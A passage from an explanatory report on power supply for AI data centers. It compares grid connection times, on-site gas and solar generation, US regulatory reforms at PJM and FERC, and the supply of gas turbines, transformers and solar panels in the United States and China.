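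Reviewers check whether the design meets limits on power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A 2024 national plan set the limit at 1.25 for new large data centers and 1.2 for those in the national computing hubs, where the 80% target for renewable electricity also applies.

In China, a data center developer applies for power to State Grid or, in five southern provinces, to China Southern Power Grid. The grid company chooses a substation and voltage and sends back a supply plan. The developer builds the equipment on its own land, the grid company inspects it, and the two sign a contract before the power comes on. Government guidance from 2020 limits the grid company's own steps to roughly 20 to 30 working days for high-voltage customers, not counting construction. In urban areas, the grid company generally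 also pays for the line up to the edge of the customer's property, which avoids a dispute over who pays that is common in the United States.

Most of the wait is therefore for permits and substations. Anthropic estimated that construction permits in China take three to six months. A new high-voltage substation often takes one to two years, and the developer can construct the data center at the same time. That suggests a total of roughly one and a half to two and a half years for a large site, or less where an existing substation has spare capacity. The estimate is rough because none of the regions that Song and colleagues compare is in China.

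That wait would be similar to Dallas's and much shorter than Virginia's. China's advantage comes partly from planning. Local governments designate industrial parks for data centers, and the grid company can plan the parks' substations before a tenant arrives. Provincial energy reviews also discourage speculative requests, although they didn't stop local governments from approving many sites that later stood half empty.

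### Is connection "a non-issue" in China?

Rui Ma's account of developers who treated energy as a given has led some people to call grid connection a non-issue in China. That seems about right for a national computing hub in Inner Mongolia or Gansu, but several cases contradict it elsewhere:

- Beijing banned new data centers from its central districts in 2018. In the rest of the city it allowed only cloud data centers with a PUE below 1.4.
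- Shanghai limited new data centers to 60,000 server racks in total through 2020. At about 5 kilowatts per rack, that is only 300 MW.
- Inner Mongolia ordered cryptocurrency mines to close in 2021 after it missed its national energy targets.
- Local governments have approved very few direct lines from wind or solar farms to computing facilities, even where provincial rules allow them.

In each of these cases the obstacle was government permission, and a government that wants more AI can change its rules faster than a utility can build a substation. Since 2021 Beijing has steered data centers toward the western hubs instead of simply refusing them. But permission can also disappear quickly, as it did for the cryptocurrency miners. And a quick connection in Gansu is little help to a developer that needs to be near customers in Shanghai.

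### Generating power on site

On-site generation is power produced at the data center, with or without a grid connection. It lets a developer start computing before the utility is ready to supply power. According to a figure cited in Works in Progress, 62% of data centers are considering going off the grid, though the figure doesn't measure how many will do so.

The best-known example is xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. When it came online in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. That is enough to run about 6,000 GPUs, at roughly 1.3 kW each including cooling and other equipment, but xAI was installing 100,000.

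xAI brought in gas turbines, many of them on trailers, and eventually installed 422 MW of them. It also added large batteries to smooth the sudden changes in demand that AI training causes. A new substation was delivering 150 MW by May 2025, less than a year after xAI announced the project. The company planned to keep some of the turbines as backup once the grid could supply the site.

The 422 MW is nameplate capacity. Some turbines have to stand by in case others fail, and gas turbines lose output in hot weather, so the site could rely on perhaps 300–350 MW. That is still about 40 times the grid power it was first offered.

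xAI paid for its speed in other ways. Small turbines burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a large power plant, and they emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Residents and environmental groups objected that the company was running turbines without air permits in an area that already had poor air quality. xAI said that temporary units didn't need them. In July 2025 the county health department approved permits for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 MW.

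Other developers can copy xAI only if they can get turbines, and new orders now take several years to fill. Companies that have already secured turbines can still move quickly, and some developers use smaller gas engines or fuel cells instead.

### What a delay costs

In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (November 2026), Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues studied when it makes sense for a data center to leave the grid. They compared a grid connection with three off-grid designs: gas turbines with diesel backup, and two versions of solar panels with batteries. They modeled a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs and a maximum draw of about 131 MW at 4,317 locations across the continental United States.

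One solar version converted the panels' direct current into alternating current, which most data centers use today. The other kept direct current throughout the site. Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so the second version needed less conversion equipment and wasted less power. It was 18% cheaper on average, a saving of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

For each off-grid design, the researchers simulated every hour of a typical year and searched for the cheapest system that could supply the full load 99% of the time. The cost of solar systems depended mainly on the worst stretch of cloudy days. A site in Colorado and one in northern California received about the same sunlight over a year, but power cost 21 cents per kilowatt-hour in Colorado and 61 cents in California, which had longer periods of fog.

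Before counting delays, the grid was usually cheapest. The researchers then added the value of the computing that a company loses while it waits:

speed-adjusted cost = (building and running costs + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

The model discounted costs and electricity at 7% a year and valued lost computing at $2.40 per GPU-hour, the market price for renting an H100. Solar with batteries took two years to build, gas took about four, and a grid connection took two and a half to five, depending on the state.

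| Time to build gas | Solar with batteries is cheapest | Gas is cheapest | Grid is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 years | 85% of locations | Almost none | 15% |
| 3 years | 55% | 35% | 9% |

A data center can lose far more money by waiting for power than by paying a high price for it. An H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment use about 1 kilowatt-hour each hour, which would cost 27 cents with expensive solar power, while the GPU can earn $2.40. If 100,000 GPUs sit idle for a year, they lose about $2.1 billion of rental income. Paying 27 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 6 would cost the same site about $190 million extra a year, so one year of delay costs as much as 11 years of the higher power price.

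The study's estimate of $2.40 per GPU-hour probably overstates the loss for many companies. A developer that knows its power will arrive in 2030 can wait to buy the chips, or install them at another site. It then loses only the profit it could have made, which is much less than the rental price because that price also has to cover the cost of the chips. For a company that already has chips in a warehouse, $2.40 is reasonable and may even be low. At the median location, solar beats the grid only if lost computing is worth more than $1.61 per GPU-hour.

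The grid waits in the study are also uncertain. Newkirk and colleagues had no good national data for large users, so they used the waits of power plants in each region. They assumed a three-year wait in Georgia, while Song and colleagues report five years for Atlanta. A longer wait would favor solar there. But the two-year estimate for solar assumes that developers can easily get land, and some of the safety equipment for large direct-current systems isn't yet on the market.

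The 85% is a share of mapped locations, many of them in sunny areas with few data centers. A site of the size modeled needs hundreds or thousands of acres of panels, and a 1 GW site would need nearly eight times that area. The result makes off-grid solar a serious option in the Southwest, but it doesn't mean that 85% of new data centers should be built off the grid.

### Connecting sooner in exchange for flexibility

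Utilities normally plan as if a data center will draw its maximum power when the grid is most strained. Data centers that can cut their use at those times could avoid some of the upgrades this requires, and the Duke study suggested that the United States grid could serve tens of gigawatts of such flexible demand. Some rules now let flexible users connect before full service is available.

In July 2026 PJM was working on two versions of this idea. One, which dealt with transmission, would let large users connect before upgrades were complete if they agreed to draw less power from the grid when nearby lines were overloaded, possibly using batteries to replace that power (PJM, *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads*, 2026).

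The other dealt with the shortage of power plants. Under PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), new users of 50 MW or more could connect without bringing their own supply, but in an emergency utilities would cut their power before anyone else's. These users could switch to backup generators during the cuts. From the 2029/30 auction, PJM would also stop buying firm capacity for them, so that other customers wouldn't have to pay for it.

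FERC rejected most of the second plan on October 9. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority over retail customers and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC accepted only the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of such users. States could still adopt similar rules, but PJM covers 13 of them, so a common approach would take time.

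PJM filed a broader plan, called Fast Energization, on November 16. Under the plan, PJM would study large users and new power plants together, require money and proof of readiness earlier, and offer a temporary service while upgrades are under construction. PJM (2026) expects this to shorten studies from two years to one and has asked FERC to decide within 120 days. If construction took as long as before, Virginia's seven-year lead time might fall to about six.

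Writing for a trade group of large corporate electricity buyers, Miller (2026) argued in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the combined process would slow down both new power plants and new customers. That could happen if a delay on one side held up the other, although under the present system data centers also wait for plants that PJM studies separately.

### What the federal government has changed

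The Energy Department told FERC in October 2025 to write rules for connecting large users. FERC chose a slower route and, on June 18, 2026, ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or reform their rules. The orders didn't themselves change any operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

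The operators replied in November with different plans. Besides PJM's combined studies, they proposed rules on flexibility, on users that bring their own capacity, and on showing who causes which costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Even if FERC approves them all, the plans will leave out much of the country. Texas's grid is mostly outside FERC's authority, and Georgia has no regional operator. Of the three American areas in the table of lead times, only Virginia would benefit directly.

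FERC has gone further for data centers that sit beside a power plant and connect to it. Such a site may need only part of its power from the grid. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to create three new services for these sites, and in June 2026 it settled many of the terms (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions*, 2026). The first service lasts only until upgrades are complete, the second guarantees power up to an agreed limit, and the third provides power only when the grid has room. For example, a 1 GW data center beside an 800 MW gas plant could contract for a guaranteed 200 MW from the grid, but it would have to reduce its computing if the plant failed.

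Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that FERC has also approved interruptible service for large power users in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains. A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the utility cut them off in an emergency.

Flexible users also have to behave predictably. On July 22, 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers in PJM switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on a transmission line, the largest such event in PJM's history. PJM (2026) has proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected through small disturbances. To comply, owners may have to change backup systems they designed to protect the computers at the first sign of trouble.

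### Local opposition

A project can also fail before its developer finishes the application. Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and local governments control zoning in most of the United States. Data Center Watch, run by the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American data center projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. About $46 billion of that was delayed and might still go ahead.

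St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centers in August 2025 after residents objected to a 440-acre proposal. Several counties in Georgia also paused approvals that year while they wrote new zoning rules. Song and colleagues report that a utility authority near Detroit suspended water service to one data center for 12 months in 2026.

Most of these decisions move a data center instead of preventing it. Tucson's city council voted in August 2025 against annexing the site of a large data center called Project Blue, and the developer then pursued it outside the city with a design that needs much less water. But moving can mean a new application and a new grid study. If residents push developers away from places with spare grid capacity, a one-year moratorium could delay a project by several years.

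Chinese residents have much less ability to stop a project that local officials support. A data center employs few people once it opens, so officials may object if it would use up energy they could give to a factory with more jobs.

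## Who makes the turbines and transformers

A data center with permits and a place in the queue still needs equipment that few factories can make. Turbines drive the generators in nearly every power plant except solar farms, and transformers change the voltage at each step between the plant and the chips. The United States is short of gas turbines and large transformers. China relies on foreign companies for the best gas turbines, but gas plants are only about 4% of its generating capacity.

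Most of the new firm capacity that American companies hope to build needs gas turbines, while most of China's comes from coal plants, which need only steam turbines. A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin its blades. A steam turbine runs on steam from a coal boiler or a nuclear reactor. Many gas plants use both kinds, boiling water with the gas turbine's exhaust to drive a steam turbine that supplies about a third of the plant's output.

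### The queue for gas turbines

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. The table shows their position in mid-2026.

| | Orders not yet delivered | Yearly output | Expansion plans | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW, plus 63 GW of reservations | about 20 GW | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 | about 5 years |
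| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15–16 GW | 15 more medium-sized turbines | about 3 years |
| Mitsubishi (large turbines) | 32–35 GW | – | double its 2024 capacity | – |

The figures come mainly from GE Vernova (2026) and Jaffe (2026), *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. GE Vernova's widely reported backlog of 116 GW includes reservations, which customers pay for to hold a factory slot before placing a firm order. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) gives the split between reservations and firm orders. Siemens Energy has a larger backlog of firm orders than GE Vernova.

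GE Vernova's output target is also higher than its recent deliveries. It shipped 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of 12 GW a year, and expected to reach 20 GW a year in the third. If it meets its targets and expands steadily between them, it will make about 113 GW by the end of 2030, so the 116 GW already under contract would keep its factories busy into 2031. This matches what its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in July. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that the company was by then taking reservations for 2031.

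Waits vary by model and maker. Newkirk and colleagues cite quotes of four to seven years, longer than the three years Siemens Energy gives. In June 2026 Siemens Energy had no open slots before its 2028 fiscal year, and those for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). The company expected its orders and reservations together to reach 90–100 GW by the end of September.

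The three companies' combined commitments are therefore around 240–250 GW worldwide. American developers alone have proposed about 250 GW of gas plants. Even if steam turbines supplied a third of that, the plants would need about two-thirds of the three companies' commitments. Other buyers include Brazil, Qatar, Oman and Japan, so many of the American plants can't have a turbine reserved.

Projects further along seem more likely to be built. In *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (2026), Taylor and Reolfi of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American nonprofit, analyzed the plans developers report to EIA. Developers had 51.6 GW of fossil fuel plants planned at the start of 2025 and canceled only 1.5 GW during the year. The remaining plants could still open late, and Taylor and Reolfi name turbine supply as one of the main obstacles.

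At their current targets, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together make about 35 GW of turbines a year. If half went to the United States and ran 85% of the time, they would supply an average of about 15 GW. All American AI data centers together used an average of roughly 10 GW in 2025. One year's turbines could therefore more than double the power available to American AI, but only if utilities, factories and other customers got none of them. Utilities expect peak demand to grow by about 22 GW a year, so they need many of the same machines.

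Data centers are well placed to outbid other buyers. A Siemens Energy executive told investors that customers were paying extra for early delivery and that speed was "currently more critical than efficiency". The company's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said American data centers had taken so much capacity that many other buyers had put off their decisions.

Estimates of the full cost of a new American gas plant have also risen, from around $1,000 per kilowatt a few years ago to more than $2,000. At $2,000 per kilowatt, a 1 GW plant costs $2 billion, which is still small compared with the tens of billions of dollars a 1 GW AI data center costs.

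### Why output grows slowly

The hardest parts of a gas turbine to make are in the hot section, just behind the flame. In the most advanced turbines, the gas reaches about 1,600°C, well above the melting point of the nickel alloys in the blades. The blades don't melt because air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating shields their surface.

A foundry makes such a blade by forming wax around a ceramic core shaped like the cooling channels. Workers build a ceramic shell around the wax, melt the wax out and pour in the alloy under vacuum. They then cool the metal slowly from one end so it solidifies as a single crystal or as long crystals running the length of the blade. Ordinary metal tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between crystals. Chemicals then dissolve the core, and inspectors reject blades with even small flaws.

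Only a handful of foundries can cast hot-section turbine blades at scale. Two American companies, Howmet Aerospace and Precision Castparts, are among the largest, and both also supply jet engine makers. A new foundry needs years to train workers and prove that its blades last. Turbine makers also compete for blades with the owners of existing turbines, who replace theirs every few years.

The coatings usually contain yttrium, a metal that China refines in far larger amounts than any other country. In April 2025 China began requiring licenses to export yttrium and several other rare earths, and by the end of that year some coating makers were short of yttrium. A blade needs very little of it, so other suppliers could eventually meet the demand, but none could replace Chinese production quickly.

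Turbine makers also have a financial reason to expand cautiously. American orders collapsed after a building boom around 2000, and demand for large gas turbines fell again in the late 2010s, when General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business. A factory that opens in 2030 has to earn back its cost over the following decades. An analyst at the bank BNP Paribas said that GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW would depend on securing enough future orders. Mitsubishi's chief financial officer, Hiroshi Nishio, said that doubling capacity did not mean the company would immediately seek twice as many orders.

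Demand has held up so far, though some of it will disappear before the new capacity is ready if the makers are right to be cautious. GE Vernova took $29.3 billion of orders across all its businesses in the third quarter of 2026, 96% more than a year earlier excluding acquisitions and similar effects, according to the German news report *GE Vernova* (2026). Siemens Energy now expects the world to install 110–120 GW of gas turbines a year, up from its earlier forecast of 90–100 GW. The industry would have to expand a great deal to reach that level, since the current targets of its two largest Western makers total only about 35 GW.

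Buyers can partly avoid the queue by choosing smaller turbines. In the second quarter GE Vernova sold 61 aeroderivative turbines, which it adapts from jet engines. Each produces 30 to 50 MW, so together they amount to roughly 2–3 GW. They suit data centers that generate power on site, but like larger turbines, they need hot-section parts.

### China's gas turbines

China's three big power-equipment makers, Dongfang Electric, Shanghai Electric and Harbin Electric, have built large gas turbines with foreign partners for two decades. Dongfang worked with Mitsubishi, Harbin with General Electric, and Shanghai first with Siemens and later with Ansaldo Energia of Italy. The partners let them make casings, rotors and other parts, but kept the most valuable hot-section technology to themselves. Chinese plants have therefore imported many of their blades and relied on foreign companies for major repairs.

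Chinese companies have since developed their own designs:

- Dongfang's 50 MW G50 entered commercial service in Guangdong in 2023, and Dongfang has begun to export it.
- The state aircraft engine company has a 110 MW turbine.
- A 300 MW turbine, which a state-led group developed, fired for the first time in Shanghai in October 2024.

The largest Western and Japanese models produce more than 550 MW and run hotter, so they get more electricity from the same gas. The 300 MW machine belongs roughly to the generation that foreign makers introduced in the 1990s. The company also has to show that the blades last for tens of thousands of hours, which takes years of operation no matter how quickly it can build the machine.

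Even under a foreign embargo on gas turbines, China would still add far more firm capacity than the United States. If a fifth of the coal, gas and other thermal capacity that China added in 2025 ran on gas, then without those gas plants China would have added about 87 GW of firm capacity instead of 103 GW, excluding batteries. The United States added about 5 GW on the same basis.

### Steam and water turbines

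Steam turbines are easier to make than gas turbines because they run much cooler. Even the most efficient coal plants use steam at around 600°C, which special steels can withstand without internal cooling or single-crystal casting. Foreign companies also shared this technology more fully. From the early 1980s, Westinghouse and later others licensed their designs to Chinese factories, which learned to build and then improve them. China now makes standard 1 GW coal units, along with nearly all the turbines and generators for its new reactors. Dongfang and Harbin also built the world's most powerful water turbines, the 1 GW units at the Baihetan dam.

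The power plants China opens are a good guide to how much equipment its factories can make. If gas again made up a fifth of the thermal capacity added in 2025, Chinese factories supplied about 90 GW of turbines and generators for the non-gas thermal, hydropower and nuclear plants that opened that year. That is more than twice what GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together plan to make for the whole world in 2026.

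Dongfang Electric made around 50 GW of generating equipment in 2024, including some wind turbines, and Shanghai Electric and Harbin Electric each make tens of gigawatts a year. Steam turbines for coal plants make up a large part of all three companies' output. If China built more coal plants to meet a sudden rise in electricity demand from AI, it could probably get the turbines from domestic manufacturers, although a new plant still takes two to three years to build.

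The United States makes steam turbines too, but mainly for gas plants and for replacing old machines. Its last large coal plant opened in 2013. An American utility that tried to build a coal plant to avoid the gas turbine queue would have trouble finding a boiler maker, a construction company and workers with recent experience. It would also pay more for the plant and risk a later government restricting its emissions.

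### Wind turbines

China is even further ahead in wind. According to BloombergNEF, the world's four largest turbine suppliers in 2024 were all Chinese, led by Goldwind. Goldwind alone installed about 20 GW, more than three times the wind capacity that the United States added in 2025. Chinese factories supplied nearly all of the 119 GW that China installed in 2025.

Chinese manufacturers are also making very large turbines for deep water. Yew and Wen visited OceanX, a floating platform with two turbines that Ming Yang Smart Energy built off southern China. The company plans a 50 MW version, about three times as powerful, as early as 2027. It says OceanX cost a fraction as much as Western competitors' platforms, but the cost of one demonstration project is a poor guide to the price of hundreds.

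American factories can assemble wind turbines faster than developers have recently installed them, so manufacturing isn't the main limit on wind power in the United States, although many blades and components come from abroad. Martucci reports that GE Vernova's wind orders fell sharply in the second quarter of 2026 because of weak American demand for onshore turbines. The tax and permit policies behind that weak demand could change within months, but suppliers that have closed a factory would need longer to reopen it.

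Chinese makers could supply cheaper turbines, but they sell almost none in the United States. The United States has had duties on Chinese wind towers since 2013, and the Commerce Department opened a national security investigation into imported wind turbines in August 2025. Utilities also worry that Chinese companies could control equipment through software. American wind farms still depend on China for some materials, especially the rare earth magnets in many offshore turbines.

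### What a large transformer does

Transformers have no moving parts in their basic design. Two coils of wire, called windings, surround a steel core. Alternating current in the first winding creates a magnetic field that reverses many times a second, and the changing field produces a voltage in the second winding. The voltages have the same ratio as the numbers of turns:

V₂ ÷ V₁ = N₂ ÷ N₁

A substation beside a data center might lower the voltage from 230 kV to 34.5 kV, so its transformer's first winding needs about 6.7 times as many turns as the second. The current rises by the same factor, apart from small losses. Power plants use transformers to raise the generator's voltage before the electricity enters the grid.

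The US government calls a transformer large if it can handle at least 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for most purposes is about 100 MW. A 1 GW data center could run on four 300 MVA transformers with one spare, though many sites would use more and smaller ones. The data center would also need hundreds of much smaller transformers near the servers.

These numbers are modest compared with the national market. Ten 1 GW sites would need about 50 large transformers, plus more for the power plants and substations that serve them, while the whole country bought roughly 750 in 2019. The five for each site might cost $50 million, around 0.1% of the price of a 1 GW AI data center. AI companies can easily afford to pay more than utilities, but that doesn't help much when the factory is fully booked for two years.

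### Why transformers take so long to make

Utilities order most large transformers to their own specifications, which differ in voltage, space at the substation, noise limit and required behavior during a short circuit. Engineers spend months on a design that the factory may build only once or twice, which makes the work hard to automate.

The core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, which contains about 3% silicon. Steelmakers roll the steel into sheets roughly a quarter of a millimeter thick and heat the coils to around 1,200°C for several days. Crystals that point along the sheet grow and absorb their neighbors until nearly all point the same way. The steel then magnetizes easily in that direction and wastes less energy each time the magnetic field reverses. Workers stack thousands of insulated sheets to form one core.

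Skilled workers wind a transformer's copper coils largely by hand, with paper insulation between the turns. A gap or crushed layer in the insulation can cause a failure years later, and new winders need long training before they work alone. The factory then dries the windings under vacuum for days, because moisture weakens the insulation. Finally, it lowers them into a steel tank and fills the tank with oil.

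Engineers test the finished transformer with voltages that imitate lightning strikes and with long runs at high load. If it fails, they may have to drain the oil, take the transformer apart and rebuild a winding, which can add months. A large transformer can weigh 100 to 400 tons, so moving it to the site may require a special railcar and reinforced bridges.

### Supply in the two countries

Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, estimated in August 2025 that American supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand that year. It put the shortfall for distribution transformers, the smaller ones that serve neighborhoods and businesses, at 10%. Demand for power transformers had risen 116% since 2019, and demand for those that connect power plants to the grid had risen 274%.

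| Power transformers, 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supply made at home | about 20% | nearly all |
| Usual delivery time | 128 weeks; 144 for power plants | roughly a year |
| Price | 77% higher than in 2019 | generally much lower |

Most of the projects affected by a 30% shortfall still get transformers, but they wait longer. Buyers who plan ahead reserve factory capacity before they have chosen a site, which helps them but can lengthen the queue for everyone else, as speculative requests for grid connections do. Yew and Wen cite an IEA finding that waits for critical grid components have doubled in three years.

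Data centers are a growing part of the demand. GE Vernova's grid equipment division, which sells transformers and switchgear, received more than $5 billion of data center orders in the first half of 2026, over twice its data center orders for all of 2025. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reported in August that Siemens Energy also linked its transformer orders to data centers.

By most estimates, China makes more than half of the world's transformers. Its largest manufacturers, including TBEA and China XD, grew by supplying State Grid, whose long-term plans let factories order steel and train workers years in advance. They also make transformers for ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines, something few companies elsewhere have done. Some have imported key components, such as the switches that adjust a transformer's voltage while it is running, but Chinese suppliers are replacing these imports.

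Foreign demand for Chinese transformers is starting to compete with domestic demand. China's transformer exports rose by about a third in 2025, to around 65 billion yuan ($9 billion), and some factories had orders lasting into 2027. Even so, the Chinese government could tell state-owned makers to serve domestic projects first. The US government would have much less influence over a factory in South Korea or Mexico.

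### Imports, tariffs and security

The United States depended on imported transformers long before the AI boom. The Energy Department found that imports supplied more than 80% of the large transformers sold in 2019, while domestic factories used only about 40% of their capacity. Foreign makers often charged less, and American factories had trouble finding workers and suitable steel. South Korea, Mexico, Canada and several European countries have been important suppliers.

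Yew and Wen quote Wen Yonggang, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, as saying that the United States is "heavily dependent" on transformer imports from countries including China. The United States does depend on imports, but China has been a minor supplier of the largest transformers. It plays a bigger role in smaller transformers and components. According to Wood Mackenzie, American imports of Chinese high-power transformers grew several times over between 2022 and 2025. Buyers who can't wait two years for a transformer have turned to China despite a 25% tariff on Chinese transformers, in place since 2018.

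Security concerns limit American purchases of Chinese transformers. Modern transformers carry sensors and electronic controls, and officials fear that a supplier could hide a way to disable them. In 2019 the federal government diverted a large Chinese transformer bound for a substation in Colorado to a national laboratory for inspection, but it never published evidence of tampering. In December 2020 the Energy Department barred utilities that serve critical military sites from buying certain Chinese grid equipment, but the next administration revoked the order four months later. Many utilities still avoid Chinese suppliers for important substations, partly because a future government might make them replace the equipment.

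Tariffs on metals affect transformers from every country. The United States raised its general tariff on steel and aluminum to 50% in June 2025 and put the same rate on many copper products in August. Officials have since changed the rates and the list of covered goods. A tariff on finished transformers still encourages companies to build them in the United States, but a tariff on the steel and copper inside them makes that more expensive.

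The problem is worst for electrical steel. Cleveland-Cliffs, with plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio, is the only American company that makes the grain-oriented kind, and it can't supply every grade and amount that a larger transformer industry would need. American factories have often bought finished cores from Canada or Mexico instead, which for years let them avoid the tariff on the steel. But the steel is not scarce everywhere. China's production has grown so fast that the German company Thyssenkrupp halted some of its output in late 2025, blaming cheap imports from Asia. Some of the American shortage therefore comes from trade policy, which the government could ease faster than anyone could build a steel mill.

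### The new American factories

Several foreign companies are expanding in the United States:

| Company and site | Investment | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama | about $200 million | 2027 |
| Siemens Energy, North Carolina | $150 million | around 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, Virginia | $457 million | 2028 |
| Hyosung, Tennessee | $157 million | 2028 |

Hyundai expects its project to raise its output in Alabama by about 30%, and Hyosung expects an increase of more than 50% in Tennessee. The other two projects are new production lines for large transformers. The American company Eaton is spending $340 million on a factory in South Carolina for smaller transformers, which data centers need in far greater numbers.

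The announced projects look too small to close the supply gap, based on a rough calculation from Wood Mackenzie's figures. If supply covers 70% of demand and a fifth of that supply is domestic, American factories meet about 14% of demand. To close the 30% gap without more imports, they would have to meet 44%, which is about three times their current output. The announced projects look closer to doubling it. That would shrink the gap by about half if demand and imports stayed the same, and by less if demand kept growing.

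Some other large investments add little or no American output. GE Vernova agreed in October 2025 to pay $5.28 billion for the half of transformer maker Prolec GE that it didn't already own, according to OE Digital's *GE Vernova Profit Tops Q3 Expectations on Equipment Orders*. The purchase gave it control of existing factories. Siemens Energy (2025) is investing €220 million in its transformer factory in Nuremberg, which could increase American supply only through imports.

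Companies can also cancel planned factories. In 2024 Cleveland-Cliffs announced plans for a $150 million factory in Weirton, West Virginia, to make distribution transformers from its own steel. It dropped the project in May 2025 after its partner withdrew.

Most of the planned dates are for the start of production or the end of construction. A new factory then has to train winders, pass its customers' inspections and work through its first custom designs. The plants that open in 2028 will probably not reach full output until 2029 or 2030, so data centers that need transformers before then will have to get most of them from existing factories or from abroad.

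## Who makes the solar panels and batteries

Buyers wait years for turbines and transformers, but solar factories can make about twice as many panels as the world installs. Most of those factories are in China. The United States can assemble enough panels and grid batteries for its own projects, but it imports most of the parts.

Solar with batteries appeals to AI companies because it can be built quickly. Newkirk and colleagues expected it to take about half as long to build as gas.

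### From polysilicon to panel

Most solar panels use crystalline silicon. Chemical plants first purify silicon into polysilicon. Furnaces melt the polysilicon and grow it into ingots, which wire saws cut into wafers a little over a tenth of a millimeter thick. Cell makers treat the wafers so that sunlight drives a current through them, and module makers connect the cells and seal them behind glass. ("Module" is the industry's word for a panel.)

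In 2025 China made 1.34 million tonnes of polysilicon and about 680 GW of wafers, according to PVTime's *Large-scale Commercialisation & Global Industrial Transformation of China’s PV and ESS Industry*. That is about 2,000 tonnes of polysilicon per gigawatt of wafers, so we can compare all the manufacturing steps in gigawatts.

| GW a year | China: capacity | China: output at early 2026 pace | US: capacity | US: output |
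|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | about 1,600 | 540 | under 35 | under 35 |
| Wafers | over 1,200 | 590 | under 10 | a few |
| Silicon cells | about 1,300 | 520 | at most 16 | at most 16 |
| Silicon panels | about 1,200 | 400 | 61 | 37.5 |
| Thin-film panels | small | small | 16 | 14 |

The Chinese output figures are twice the first-half totals in TaiyangNews' *China's H1 2026 Solar PV Installations Drop 66% YoY*. The Chinese capacity figures are rougher, because most are calculated from the output and utilization rates for early 2025 in TaiyangNews' *CPIA Revises 2025 China Solar Projections Up To 300 GW AC*. China makes more cells than panels because it exports many cells to panel factories abroad.

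*Mapping the gaps in the US solar supply chain* (Ramadan, 2026), the source of the American panel figures, concludes that the United States can already assemble all the panels it needs. The country has much less capacity for the earlier manufacturing steps. *Section 232 may offer 'limited prospects' for US solar wafer capacity* (Norman, 2026) estimates that American cell capacity is roughly 50 GW below panel capacity, which leaves at most 16 GW of cell capacity. Even if those cell factories ran at full capacity, makers of silicon panels would have to import more than half of their cells.

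Wafers are even scarcer than cells. Touriño Jacobo's *Wafers lag in 2027 US solar supply chain forecast* (2026) lists only two companies, Corning and Qcells, with American wafer capacity operating or planned for 2026. It reports a 2027 forecast of just over 10 GW of wafers for more than 30 GW of cells. The factories under construction would leave a similar imbalance. Ramadan's *Which announcements are becoming reality in the US PV manufacturing boom?* (2026) counts 55.9 GW of cell capacity but only 13.3 GW of wafer capacity.

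Thin-film panels are the part of American solar manufacturing that depends least on China. First Solar, an American company, deposits a thin layer of cadmium telluride directly onto glass, so it needs no polysilicon, wafers or separate cells. Its factories account for nearly all of the 14 GW in the table. It isn't completely independent of China, which is the largest refiner of tellurium and has required export licenses for it since February 2025.

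### Why Chinese factories are half idle

Polysilicon prices rose several-fold between 2020 and 2022. Companies borrowed heavily to build new plants, often with help from local governments that wanted the jobs. According to Caixin Global (2025), China's polysilicon capacity grew nearly sevenfold between 2020 and the end of 2024, to 3.2 million tonnes, and capacity for wafers, cells and panels more than quadrupled.

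Demand grew too, but much more slowly than factory capacity. In 2025 the world's factories could have made 1,430 GW of panels but made 694 GW, of which China made 575 GW (TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*). Chinese demand fell in 2026 after the change in solar pricing. In the first half of the year, prices fell 42% for polysilicon, 29% for wafers and 28% for cells, Caixin Global (2026) reports. Panel prices rose 3%, probably because foreign buyers hurried to order before China ended its export tax rebate.

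The largest manufacturers lost about 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026). They keep producing partly because a closed plant earns nothing while its owner still has to repay the loans, and partly because each company would rather a competitor closed first.

China's government has been trying since 2025 to stop "involution", its term for competition so intense that nobody profits, but has struggled to find a way. Polysilicon makers planned a joint company to buy and close excess plants, but in January 2026 the market regulator warned them that agreeing on prices and output could break antimonopoly law. In August, eight leading producers made a new pledge to act together against destructive pricing (Willis, 2026, *Tongwei, GCL Tech, Daqo among eight polysilicon leaders*).

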